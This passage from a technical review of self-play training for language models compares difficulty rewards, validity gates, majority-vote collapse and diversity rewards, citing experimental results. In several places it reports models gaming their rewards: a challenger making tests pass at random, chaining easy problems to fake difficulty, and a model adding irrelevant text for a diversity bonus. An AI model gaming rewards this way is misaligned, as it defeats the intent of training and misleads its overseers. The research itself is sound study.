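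In one run, the challenger learned quickly and had only a weak penalty for moving away from its starting point. It earned a reward only when the solver's pass rate was between 5% and 75%. Its puzzles became so easy that the pass rate approached 100% and its reward fell to zero. Since all puzzles outside that range earned the same zero, the reward could no longer guide the challenger back to harder puzzles, much as lowering virulence didn't help after disengagement.

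Allen and Stäblein then slowed the challenger's learning, strengthened the penalty and took half of the solver's puzzles from a fixed collection. They also changed the reward so that it rose gradually to a peak at a 40% pass rate. The puzzles were now too hard, and the average pass rate was 17% on steps with at least one solvable puzzle. A software fault also made the trainer discard any puzzles that didn't fill a batch of eight, so if the challenger wrote only seven solvable puzzles, the trainer discarded them all. The challenger received no reward on 71% of steps.

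They fixed the fault by filling incomplete batches with puzzles from the collection. The pass rate then moved around the 40% target, but the trained solver was no better:

| Training | Accuracy on one attempt |
| --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 24.4% |
| Fixed collection only | 54.7% |
| Self-play with the fault | 51.5% |
| Self-play without the fault | 45.5% |

The faulty run used about a sixth as many attempts as training on the fixed collection. A well-judged curriculum can't explain that efficiency, because the curriculum was mostly absent. Allen and Stäblein conclude that the curriculum wasn't what limited performance on this task. These results come from 50 test puzzles and one run per setting, and such a small model may be an unusually poor challenger. Even after training on about 400,000 example puzzles, it wrote solvable puzzles only about 20% of the time.

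### Saturation in Tool-R0

Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) achieved larger gains in *Tool-R0*, which used self-play to teach models to call software tools. The challenger writes a user's request, a list of available tools and the correct call. The challenger earns its full difficulty reward if between 25% and 75% of the solver's attempts match that call. Outside this band, the reward falls smoothly. A task with one match in eight earns 0.58, and a task with no matches earns nothing.

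A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 24.85 to 47.84 on average across five benchmarks. Without the difficulty reward, it reached 43.54, so difficulty control accounts for 4.3 points of a 23-point gain. Replacing the smooth edges with sharp cut-offs gave 44.10, almost as low as with no difficulty reward. This supports the explanation that the first Countdown failure happened because a challenger outside the band had nothing to guide it back.

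Acikgoz and colleagues also extended training from three rounds to five. The smaller models peaked around the third round and levelled off or declined slightly, while a 3-billion-parameter model kept improving. They suggest that the small models had reached a "Nash-like equilibrium" near the limit of their knowledge, where the challenger's tasks match what the solver can do. They didn't test whether either side could gain by changing its strategy, so the term describes the plateau more than it explains it. They also concede that estimated difficulty may not track what a solver can learn from a task.

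R-Zero's decline is harder to attribute to badly set difficulty. When Huang and colleagues checked the solver's answers against GPT-4o's, it scored 59%, 51.5% and 50.5% in the first three rounds, each time on that round's problems. By this measure, the problems were close to the intended difficulty just before performance fell in the fourth round.

### What a 50% pass rate leaves out

A solver may get half its attempts right because it is learning something difficult or because the task is flawed. Suppose the challenger asks how many days there are from Monday to Friday, and half the solver's answers are 4 and half are 5. The solver may understand both readings, but R-Zero's challenger still earns its full reward. A task with a wrong answer key can also appear ideally difficult if the key matches a mistake that the solver makes half the time, as in the earlier problem about the car.

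Huang and colleagues argue that their filter also removes ambiguous problems, because very low agreement often indicates a badly posed question. The filter catches these problems when the answers vary widely, but a question with two reasonable readings can pass. Removing the filter lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average from 49.07 to 47.35 and its general reasoning average from 31.15 to 26.69. The filter clearly helps, but this comparison can't separate the effect of suitable difficulty from that of better questions. Tool-R0's rule against tasks with no matches has a similar limitation. It can exclude an answer key that the solver never agrees with, but not one that matches a common mistake.

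Selecting for difficulty could concentrate the flawed tasks. As the solver improves, it masters more of the sound tasks and they leave the target band, while the ambiguous ones stay. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate tasks are flawed, and 30 of those always fall in the band. If 30% of the sound tasks also fall in the band, flawed tasks make up about 10% of those selected. If the solver's progress reduces that 30% to 6%, the flawed share rises to 34%, even though the challenger writes no more flawed tasks than before.

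A capable challenger could also control the pass rate deliberately. Wei and colleagues describe a software test that passes at random, with the probability set to give the challenger the highest reward. Requiring the test to give the same result each time it runs on the same code doesn't prevent this, because the challenger can make the result depend on the exact text of the solver's code. Each solution then gets a consistent result, but different solutions pass or fail arbitrarily. Wei and colleagues present this as a theoretical possibility, and a challenger might never discover it.

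A task can also be a poor use of training without being flawed. Wei and colleagues point out that a challenger can combine several medium-difficulty problems and require the solver to get them all right. If the solver has an 80% chance on each problem, a chain of three has a 51% pass rate. When the solver improves to 90%, a chain of six has a 53% pass rate. The challenger can therefore keep difficulty near its target by lengthening the chain, without introducing a new kind of problem. In *SCOPE* (2026), the challenger writes tasks about documents. When the trainers removed their quality checks, it turned to generic tasks unrelated to the documents.

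*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) makes the same objection to R-Zero's reward, which measures only how confused the solver is. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) estimates difficulty with less compute by replacing repeated attempts with a probe of the model's internal activity, but a more efficient measure of difficulty wouldn't address the objection. Using regret as the reward would exclude the ambiguous question and the wrong answer key if the strong solver was good enough, but it could still reward an endless chain of arithmetic.

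Difficulty control can therefore prevent disengagement, but it doesn't select the tasks that are most useful for training. *CompassPlay* compares rewards for difficulty and usefulness on Absolute Zero's programming tasks, using a 7-billion-parameter model. With no separate training for the challenger, the model averaged 55.0 on programming and 48.0 on mathematics. Adding Absolute Zero's difficulty reward raised programming to 56.9 but left mathematics at 47.7. The version without challenger training had only one run, so the small difference in mathematics means little. A third version still excluded tasks that the solver always or never gets right, but it rewarded the challenger when the remaining tasks pushed the solver in the same direction as a small set of mathematics problems. It reached 58.4 on programming and 50.4 on mathematics.

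## The view that unchecked tasks cause collapse

Another view is that ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys cause self-play loops to collapse. If difficulty were the only concern, these flaws would only waste training time.

Most researchers have tried to improve the reward so that the solver can learn safely from whatever tasks it gets. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu and colleagues argue instead that stability depends on the data gate, and that no reward can make up for a missing one.

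### The case for a better reward

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give the fullest account of when majority-vote training works. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Suppose the solver gives its favourite answer to a question with probability $p$. If each step of training fully optimised the majority-vote reward, the new probability $p'$ would satisfy

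$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the trainer penalises changes to the model. If $e^{1/\beta}$ is 2 and the solver starts at 60%, three steps take it to 75%, 86% and 92%. Real updates go only part of the way each time, but in the same direction. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right, so voting helps where the solver's confidence matches its correctness and does damage where it doesn't.

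To test this, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 math problems. For a while, training on voted answers did as well as training on the true answers, and sometimes better. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They tuned four settings across five kinds of self-generated reward, and nearly every version eventually declined. Even the most stable one lasted only about 1,000 steps.

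Over 600 steps, the solver stayed stable when the collection had 128 problems or fewer, but not when it had 512 or more. Even training on 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong improved the solver's scores on two mathematics competitions. He and colleagues suspect that with so few problems the model memorises isolated answers and its general behaviour hardly changes. A challenger would remove this protection because it keeps supplying new problems.

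Bai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *M-GRPO*, tried to make the votes more stable by adding a second copy of the solver. The copy's weights are a running average of the solver's past weights, so they change slowly. It supplies a quarter of the answers in each vote, which makes the labels less sensitive to sudden shifts in the solver. They also discard answers that the model gave with unusually high confidence. With plain majority voting, Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 61.5% to 79.2%, then fell to 47.5% by the end of training. With both changes, it finished at 79.75%. Sampling more answers for each vote delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

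*Co-rewarding* (2025) also takes its labels from a slowly changing teacher, and its training stayed stable on two datasets where three other self-rewarding methods collapsed. When the teacher never changed, accuracy barely improved, so this kind of anchor has to change as the solver does, but more slowly. Xu and colleagues (2026), cited by Pu and colleagues, instead penalise overconfident errors directly.

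In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute collapse to training on the final answer. In their collapsed runs, the model gave the same answer to whole batches of different questions, because repeating a common answer earned reward regardless of the question. Their method still rewards agreement but leaves the answer out of the update, so training mainly changes the reasoning before it. Qwen2.5-7B's average across nine benchmarks rose from 29.5 to 43.3, compared with 43.9 for training on true answers. Majority voting reached 41.4, even with its best saved version from before the collapse.

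So changes to the reward can prevent some collapses. But all these experiments used fixed sets of questions and no challenger, and someone had in effect screened the questions before training began.

### Seven runs, with and without a gate

Pu and colleagues added a challenger to the loop and varied the gate separately from the rewards. Qwen3-4B-Base played both challenger and solver, with a different prompt for each role. In the main task, the solver predicted the outputs of Python programs. The other task had the same form but used a small language invented for the experiment, so the model had never seen it. The language has 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, `ITE(GT(x, y), SUB(x, y), 0)` means "if x is greater than y, return x − y, otherwise return 0". Every program that runs returns exactly one whole number, so no task can be ambiguous.

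The solver's reward was either grounded (based on the interpreter's output) or based on self-consistency. The challenger's reward depended on the solver's pass rate, which the trainer measured against either the interpreter's output or an output the challenger supplied. In the second case, the challenger could earn a high reward by supplying a false output, since the solver's answers would rarely match it.

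With the gate on, a Python program entered the pool only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, anything the system could parse as a task went in. Pu and colleagues ran seven of the eight possible combinations:

| Challenger marked against | Solver rewarded for | Gate | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, small language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (before training) | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
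| Interpreter | True answers | on | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Interpreter | Self-consistency | on | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Its own claims | Self-consistency | on | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Interpreter | True answers | off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own claims | True answers | off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Interpreter | Self-consistency | off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Its own claims | Self-consistency | off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, the gate mattered far more than the rewards. Every run without it lost nearly all its accuracy, and the model also collapsed on separate tests of predicting inputs and writing code. When the gate was in place, a solver rewarded only for agreeing with itself did almost as well as one rewarded for correct answers.

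In the small language, only the solvers with a self-consistency reward collapsed. The test had 150 problems, so a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04. A rise from 0.53 to 0.61 could therefore be partly luck, but a fall to 0.18 is too large to be explained by chance.

### Two ways to collapse

Solvers with a self-consistency reward collapsed by agreeing on wrong answers. Pu and colleagues tracked the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy. Without the gate, the gap in Python reached about 1.0, the largest possible value, within roughly 200 steps. The solver then could not recover, because GRPO gives no training signal once all 16 attempts earn the same reward.

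In these runs, bad tasks earned higher rewards than good tasks, so low rewards did not limit their influence or the harm they could do. A program that crashes has no correct output, but the solver can still give the same answer 16 times.

Solvers with a grounded reward collapsed for a different reason, which was that programs became ambiguous. For example, a Python program might put the words "red", "green" and "blue" into a set and return whichever comes first. Python can order such a set differently each time it starts, so the recorded answer might be "green" when another run would have returned "blue". Without the gate, the pool filled with programs whose outputs depended on this kind of randomness, on how Python displays decimals, or on side effects. The interpreter's verdict was then a poor measure of whether the solver had understood the program. The small language can't produce such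 programs, which explains why solvers with a grounded reward survived there.

This account better explains why a solver would stop learning than why it would fall from 0.14 to 0.002, because rewards that depend mostly on luck should push the model in no particular direction. Training the challenger may have contributed to the fall, since both roles shared the same weights. Huang and colleagues found that R-Zero began to decline after its first round when one model played both roles, but after its third when the models were separate. Pu and colleagues didn't try separate models.

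They did find that giving the challenger access to the truth could speed up collapse. With the gate off and a self-consistency reward for the solver, the Python run collapsed in fewer steps when the challenger's reward depended on the interpreter's output than when it depended on the challenger's own claims. They call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. Their explanation is that a challenger with access to the truth concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, which are the easiest for the solver to answer consistently.

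The evidence for this explanation is thin. The explanation is hard to reconcile with the paper's other claim that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks. The final scores in the small language also count against it: 0.38 when the challenger had access to the truth and 0.18 when it didn't. The paper reports no repeated runs, so the difference in speed could be due to chance.

### How much leakage a loop can stand

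Real filters make mistakes. To see how many mistakes a loop could tolerate, Pu and colleagues took the version in which neither reward used the truth and let each failing program past the filter with a fixed probability, called the leak rate.

At a leak rate of 0.05, the gap between reward and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on the Python test hardly changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. It was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 0.20, but only 0.004 at 0.40.

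A trainer who watched only a broad benchmark could have missed this. At a leak rate of 0.40, an average that included easier and less related tasks was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. It didn't fall below that until the leak rate reached 0.70. With a strict gate the same average was 0.619, so the damage was large, but a trainer couldn't see that without a clean run for comparison.

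The share of bad tasks in the pool depends on both the leak rate and how often the challenger's programs fail. If half of the programs fail, a leak rate of 0.2 means that one in six admitted tasks is bad. If 90% fail, the same leak rate means that nearly two in three are bad. A challenger that drifts towards failing programs therefore contaminates the pool more and more, even though the gate hasn't changed. This could be one reason the collapse is so abrupt.

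For fixed collections of tasks, other researchers have worked out how bad a verifier can be. Pu and colleagues cite two such results from 2026. Plesner and colleagues found that a verifier with up to 15% of its labels wrong still gave most of the benefit of a clean one. Rad and colleagues proved a threshold in terms of Youden's index:

$$J = \text{share of correct answers accepted} - \text{share of wrong answers accepted}$$

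The model can learn while $J$ is above zero, and training makes it worse when $J$ is below zero.

Pu and colleagues apply the same index to their gate. It admits every valid task and a share $\varepsilon$ of the invalid ones, so $J = 1 - \varepsilon$, which is still 0.6 at the leak rate where the solver had collapsed. They conclude that self-play amplifies errors, because bad tasks in the pool change what the challenger writes next. They may well be right, but the comparison is loose. The theorem is about how well a verifier judges answers, and they apply the index to a gate that screens tasks, in runs where the solver's reward involved no verifier.

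Late in training, fewer than 1% of the challenger's outputs still entered the pool. The gate's strictness doesn't seem to be responsible, because loosening it slightly didn't help. The share of outputs admitted was about the same at every leak rate up to 0.20 and rose only in runs that had collapsed. Pu and colleagues attribute the low share to too few of the challenger's tasks being at a suitable difficulty for the solver. They suggest changing the curriculum or occasionally adding outside tasks, while keeping the gate strict.

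They also tried a strict gate for 150 steps followed by a leak rate of 0.05. By step 450 accuracy had dropped to 0.420, compared with 0.674 under the strict gate. This is puzzling, because a leak rate of 0.05 from the start had ended at 0.668. A late leak may be more harmful than an early one. Alternatively, single runs may vary this much, in which case the exact thresholds in the sweep are less reliable than they seem.

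### R-Zero's falling label accuracy

R-Zero labels its tasks by majority vote, with no interpreter to check the answers. Huang and colleagues compared these labels with GPT-4o's answers and found that their accuracy fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. A separate check of the 4-billion-parameter model's labels against Google's Gemini found a larger drop, from 71.0% in the first round to 42.2% in the fourth, when the model's score fell.

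This looks like a slow version of the contamination that Pu and colleagues describe, although R-Zero's score never dropped below its starting level. Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause, because no single level of accuracy triggers the decline. Their smallest model started to get worse when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model did best at 48.8%. They suggest that the models may instead be losing diversity or amplifying their biases because they train only on their own output.

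However, the figure of 70.6% belongs to the round in which the smallest model reached its peak. If the labels from each round are the ones each model trained on in that round, as seems to be the case, the following round is the one to look at:

| Model size (parameters) | Labels correct in its best round | Labels correct in the next round | Change in mathematics score in the next round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
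| 0.6 billion | 70.6% | 53.4% | −0.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 55.2% | 52.2% | −2.2 |
| 4 billion | 48.8% | 42.2% | −2.6 |

The smallest model's largest drop, 2.1 points, came one round later, when 50.8% of its labels were correct. Each model's largest drop therefore happened when between 42% and 52% of its labels were correct, a much narrower range than the comparison between 48.8% and 70.6% suggests. This makes wrong labels a more plausible cause of the collapse than Huang and colleagues allow. But label accuracy generally fell as training went on, so anything else that worsened over time would fit the pattern too.

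A model's own labels don't necessarily get worse over repeated rounds. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model starts with some labelled problems and then labels others itself. Its labels became more accurate over three rounds, even as it selected harder problems. But these problems already existed, and no challenger was making new ones to suit the model's current ability.

### A gate built on optimisation software

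Software can check tasks in some other subjects as strictly as in programming. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, trained a model on optimisation problems, such as deciding how many tables and chairs a workshop should make to earn the most from its wood and labour. The challenger writes a story, the matching equations and code to solve them. The solver sees only the story and must write its own equations and code.

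Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, first tries to solve the challenger's equations. The challenger gets no reward if the equations are unreadable or contradictory, or if they allow unlimited profit. Otherwise, Gurobi's optimum becomes the reference answer. The challenger's reward then depends on whether its own code reaches that optimum and whether the equations have a substantial structure, with variables that interact through shared constraints. The target numbers of variables and constraints are set to match problems that are moderately hard for the current solver. The trainer then drops any problem that the solver gets right in all eight attempts or in none.

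After 15 rounds, Qwen3-8B-Base's score on 1,492 test problems had risen from 68.4% to 90.3%. StepORLM, which was trained on 50,000 examples from experts and a stronger language model, scored 90.4% overall but led by 77.5% to 58.6% on one of the harder benchmarks.

This is good evidence that a strictly gated loop can work in another subject and with a larger model. Jiang and colleagues never removed the gate, though, so their results don't show whether it keeps the loop stable. They did find that the reward still matters when a gate is in place. Replacing the solver's graded reward with a simple right-or-wrong one lowered the final score to 79.9%, and doing the same for the challenger lowered it to 86.9%. Pu and colleagues' argument is about avoiding collapse, so it's compatible with the reward having a large effect on how much a stable loop learns.

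The supply of suitable tasks also seems to have held up better. Over the whole run, the solver failed all eight attempts on 55.7% of the valid problems, succeeded at least seven times on 12.0%, and succeeded one to six times on the remaining 32.3%. The figure of under 1% from Pu and colleagues isn't directly comparable, because it covers only the late stage of training and counts invalid programs too.

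Even this gate can let through a flawed problem, because Gurobi checks the equations while the solver works from the story. Suppose the equations limit the workshop to 40 chairs but the story doesn't mention the limit. Gurobi will solve the equations correctly, but its answer will be wrong for the story. Jiang and colleagues instruct the challenger to make the two match, and they rely on the solver's attempts to expose mismatches. Dropping the problems that the solver always fails probably removes many mismatched ones, but a mismatched problem stays in if the solver sometimes happens to reach the recorded answer.

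### What a gate can't guarantee

A strict validity gate doesn't guarantee stability in general, although Pu and colleagues say it is sufficient under every reward they tested. Bai and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on human-written mathematics questions with definite answers, which are much like the tasks a validity gate is meant to deliver. The model still collapsed under plain majority voting. He and colleagues saw similar declines with a different collection of problems.

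The way the trainers scored agreement might explain the difference. Pu and colleagues gave partial reward for partial agreement, whereas majority voting is all or nothing. Their solver also trained on fewer tasks. At eight tasks per step for at most 700 steps, it saw no more than 5,600, counting repeats, while the unstable runs with 512 or more problems went through 19,200 in 600 steps. The gated runs with a self-consistency reward might have declined in the same way if they had continued. A safer conclusion is that the Python loop needed the gate, and that the gate was enough for as long as the experiment lasted.

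The experiment also covers only one small model and two closely related tasks. A larger model might write fewer broken programs and so depend less on a filter. In subjects with no interpreter or optimisation software, a trainer can't build this kind of filter and has to fall back on something like R-Zero's check for agreement.

A strict gate, where one is available, ensures that a task has one definite answer, which guards against what would be false gains under the interaction requirement. It doesn't ensure that the task is worth learning. A challenger that had drifted into writing only arithmetic programs could pass the gate every time.

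## The view that the tasks run out of novelty

A strict gate can't stop a challenger from writing the same valid task over and over. Some researchers think loops stall because the challenger repeats itself in ways that ordinary measures of diversity miss. Their remedy is to measure diversity better and reward it.

R-Zero already penalises repetition, but its curriculum still narrowed. It groups the questions in each batch by BLEU, a score for how many short runs of words two texts share, and deducts more reward from questions in larger groups. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, sorted questions into 128 clusters with an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. The untrained model's questions covered 89 clusters, but R-Zero's covered only 65. One cluster held 951 questions, more than a third of the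 total, and almost all of them asked for the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another.

A score based on counting words can recover without the questions becoming more varied. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) tracks the variety of two-word sequences in R-Zero's questions. The score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, then rose again mainly because the questions had become extremely long.

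### R-Diverse

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "diversity illusion" and divides it into two kinds. The local illusion arises because R-Zero compares questions only within a batch, so the challenger can return to old themes in later rounds without penalty. The surface illusion arises because differently worded questions can need the same skill. For example, a puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits is solved the same way as one about cars and motorcycles.

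Against the local illusion, they store an embedding of every past question that passed the difficulty filter. They then compare each new question with the store $M$, using a similarity score that is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The penalty is

$$P = \tfrac12\,[\text{max similarity to } M - 0.5]_+ + \tfrac12\,[\text{mean similarity to } M - 0.25]_+$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The maximum catches near-copies of a single old question, and the mean catches questions on well-worn themes. A question with a maximum of 0.9 and a mean of 0.35 loses 0.25, which is half the highest reward a question can earn for difficulty. The store also works a little like a coevolutionary archive, since old questions make up 30% of the solver's training set.

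To avoid being misled by surface features, they compare the questions' solution methods instead of their wording. A coding model translates each question into a short Python function meant to solve it, with the numbers as inputs and generic names like x and y in place of apples or rabbits. A second model turns the function into an embedding. The function doesn't have to be correct, as long as it roughly reflects the steps of the solution.

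They trained two sizes of Qwen3 and averaged seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 42.58 | 49.18 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.42 | 52.68 |
| SPIRAL (self-play on games) | 47.00 | – |
| Socratic-Zero (questions from an outside model) | – | 56.10 |
| R-Zero, three rounds | 49.07 | 54.69 |
| R-Zero, five rounds | 42.9 | 53.1 |
| R-Diverse, three rounds | 50.68 | 55.40 |
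| R-Diverse, five rounds | 52.59 | 56.46 |

R-Diverse avoided R-Zero's decline at both model sizes, but it is less certain that it kept improving. More than half of the smaller model's gain between the third and fifth rounds came from two AIME exams with 30 problems each, and its score on one of them had jumped between 2% and 16% from round to round. The model's scores on the much larger MATH and GSM8K benchmarks hardly changed over those two rounds.

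R-Diverse's questions became less repetitive. GPT-4o compared each new question with the three most similar old ones, and the share it judged to be duplicates fell from 59% to 53%. For R-Zero, the share rose from 71% to 84%. These levels are probably too high, because GPT-4o was instructed to answer "duplicate" when in doubt and to treat any two questions that use the same core technique as duplicates, so the opposite trends are more informative than the levels.

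Difficulty doesn't explain the result well. Li and colleagues checked each solver's answers to the next round's questions against GPT-4o's, and 47% to 51% were correct in every round. R-Zero's questions were about as difficult just before its decline.

Removing the memory penalty lowered the smaller model's final score to 49.62, and removing the skill measure lowered it to 50.50. Training without old questions gave 51.18, which suggests that forgetting also played a part.

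It's still unclear why repetition would last, since the difficulty reward should push the challenger away from problems that the solver is learning. Perhaps the rounds, at 15 solver updates each, are too short for this to happen. Or the majority-vote labels may be wrong often enough to keep the solver from mastering the problems, in which case bad labels are partly causing the repetition.

### Vocabulary dropout

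*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* describes a way to discourage repetition without measuring similarity at all. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and vocabulary dropout makes a random selection of them unavailable to the challenger:

1. Before each batch, the system keeps each token with a fixed probability, such as 75%, and blocks the rest. It never blocks the tokens that format the question and answer.
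2. The challenger writes its questions with the remaining tokens. Blocked tokens have a probability of zero, so training can't make the challenger use them.
3. The trainer scores the questions and updates the challenger, calculating probabilities over the full vocabulary.
4. The system draws a new selection for the next batch.

The same blocking applies to the trained challenger when it writes the solver's curriculum, but it is never applied to the solver. If one batch blocks "polynomial" and the next blocks "divisible", the challenger can't rely on a single template.

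The researchers intend the blocking to stand in for game rules, which language lacks. The rules of Go stop a player from repeating a favourite move forever, and blocking words stops a challenger from settling on one template. But the rules of Go also decide who wins, whereas randomly blocking words has no connection to whether a question is worth asking.

The researchers trained for five rounds and averaged six mathematics benchmarks over three runs:

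| Setting | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| R-Zero, nothing blocked | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| 15% of tokens blocked | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| 25% of tokens blocked | 36.5 | 43.8 |

Blocking a quarter of the tokens helped the larger model and hurt the smaller one. The larger model's biggest gains were on competitions with only 30 or 40 problems, but its score also rose from 23.1 to 27.7 on the 910 problems of OlympiadBench. The benefit disappeared when an 8B challenger was paired with a 4B solver, where blocking 15% of tokens lowered the average from 38.8 to 37.4.

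They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of question a set contains. A hundred identical questions score 1, and a hundred unrelated ones score 100. With no tokens blocked, the 8B challenger's cumulative set of questions scored 40.0 after one round and only 42.2 after five, so the last four rounds added almost no variety. With a quarter of the tokens blocked, the score rose from 51.1 to 57.2.

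Another experiment tested the questions separately from the loop. The researchers took the fifth-round questions from the restricted and unrestricted 8B challengers, kept those whose answers matched GPT-5-mini's, and trained a fresh 4B model on each set. The model trained on the restricted challenger's questions averaged 41.3, and the other averaged 38.2. This is good evidence that the restricted challenger's questions were better, since incorrect labels can't account for much of the difference.

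Variety may not be the only reason they were better, however. By the fifth round, just 6.4% of the unrestricted 8B challenger's questions were in the target difficulty range, compared with 17.6% with blocking. The prompt was for competition problems, but one question was how many batches Sarah needs to bake 60 cookies on five trays that hold 12 each. Two other methods, which keep the challenger's word choices from becoming too predictable, raised the 8B average to about 41.5 while hardly changing the length or make-up of the questions.

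### Learnable information

A challenger could write endless new questions about random numbers without teaching the solver anything. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that the loop has to keep adding patterns the current model can learn. They measure this with epiplexity, a quantity other researchers had recently introduced.

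Suppose a learner with limited size and computing time wants the shortest possible description of some data $X$. It can use a model $P$ that captures patterns in the data, then list whatever the model fails to predict. The best model minimises the total length:

$$P^* = \arg\min_P \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

The length of the best model, $|P^*|$, is the epiplexity, or learnable information. The other term is what still looks random to this learner. A million zeros have almost no learnable information because the pattern is trivial, and a million coin tosses have almost none because there is no pattern. A varied collection of proofs has much more, if the learner can find the patterns.

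In practice, Liu and colleagues train a model on the tasks and compare how well it predicts each token $Z_i$ before learning from it and after training ends:

$$\sum_i \left( \log \frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log \frac{1}{P_{\text{final}}(Z_i)} \right)$$

If the model first gives a token a probability of 1/8 and later 1/2, the surprise falls from 3 bits to 1 and the token contributes 2 bits. A random digit stays just as unpredictable, so it contributes nothing unless the model memorises it. This measure would exclude the program that scrambles a number, which a 50% pass-rate target rewards.

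Liu and colleagues call the three roles proposer, solver and verifier, and assume that one model plays all of them, so no role has knowledge that the others lack. The loop can still teach the model something because writing and checking a task is often easier than solving it. For example, it is easy to multiply two large primes but hard to recover them from the product. Liu and colleagues therefore see the loop as an automatic curriculum more than a game between opponents.

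As the solver improves, a fixed challenger's tasks become routine, and a fixed verifier may be unable to judge better answers. Proponents of this view recommend passing the solver's improvements back to the challenger and verifier, increasing the model's size or thinking time as training continues, and seeking outside information, which leads towards grounding tasks in documents.

The researchers tested the measure on the three kinds of programming task from Absolute Zero. Writing a program from examples contained much more learnable information than predicting outputs or finding inputs, and stronger challengers produced more of it. Learnable information increased with solver size up to a point and then decreased, which the researchers attribute to memorisation. When they ran the self-play loop, learnable information swung sharply between rounds instead of steadily increasing.

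This shows that the loop doesn't reliably add learnable information, but not that a shortage causes the stall. To show that, solvers would have to stop improving when the information runs out and resume when a trainer restores it. The vocabulary-dropout results only partly support the claim. Blocking a quarter of the tokens increased learnable information by about 35%, yet the 4B solver ended up worse than without blocking.

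### Strange tasks and unhelpful variety

Several other experiments support diversity rewards. In *OpenSIR* (2025), such a reward raised the number of mathematical concepts in the generated problems from 3,328 to 5,914, and accuracy improved by two to three points. In *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025), removing the challenger's diversity reward lowered the score of a 1.7-billion-parameter solver by about four points.

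But a challenger can also earn a diversity reward with tasks that are merely odd. Mishra rewarded questions from rarely visited clusters, multiplying this bonus by a score for suitable difficulty so that an impossible or trivial question earned nothing. Accuracy on MATH-500 depended on the strength of the bonus:

| Weight on rare clusters | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| R-Zero, for comparison | 79.60 |
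| 1 | 78.32 |
| 3 | 79.80 |
| 5 | 81.02 |
| 8 | 78.80 |

Mishra attributes the drop at the highest weight to the challenger favoring obscure clusters over good questions. This is plausible, but with 500 test problems each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so chance could explain the whole pattern.

A question can look original and still be worthless, as in an example that Li and colleagues present as evidence that questions become more sophisticated by the fifth round. In this question, a number n is "super-divisible" if dividing φ(n) by each divisor of n leaves a prime remainder, where φ(n) counts the numbers up to n that share no factor with n except 1. The task is to find the smallest such number with a further property. But 1 divides every n and always leaves a remainder of 0, which isn't prime, so no super-divisible number exists. Comparing solution methods would probably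 mark the question as novel, and a majority vote could still give it an answer.

Researchers have seen more blatant exploitation when they reward diversity in answers instead of tasks. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), a model learned to answer a mathematics question correctly and then add irrelevant text to earn the diversity bonus. When the text had to resemble the question, the model added nonsense that sounded related. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) had more success by giving the bonus only for correct answers. Rewarding variety in wrong answers made responses much longer and less accurate. The equivalent for a challenger would be to check that a task is valid before rewarding its novelty.

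That would exclude the super-divisible question but not valid tasks that nobody needs. A challenger could invent a new card game every round and ask the solver to apply its rules. The tasks would be new, checkable and full of learnable patterns, but a company that wanted software repairs would gain little from them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that not all learnable information is useful and recommend tracking task accuracy alongside learnable information.

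The skill measure in R-Diverse also works only where code can represent the solution. Yu and colleagues list the loss of task diversity as an open problem in subjects without a verifier, where difficulty is also hard to define.

### Separating lost novelty from lost relevance

To tell the two apart, a trainer needs to add variety and relevance separately. Another Stanford course project on the Countdown puzzle came close to doing this. Its challenger was a tiny network that chose how many numbers each puzzle had and how large the numbers and target were. A program then generated a solvable puzzle with those settings, so every task was valid. The challenger earned $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the solver's pass rate, plus a bonus for spreading its choices evenly across the settings. The half-billion-parameter solver ended with these average accuracies:

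| Source of puzzles | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed, curated collection | 59.0% |
| Random settings | 49.4% |
| Challenger with a weak diversity bonus | 40.5% |
| Challenger with a strong diversity bonus | 50.5–51.4% |
| Strong bonus, half of puzzles from the collection | 57.8–58.3% |

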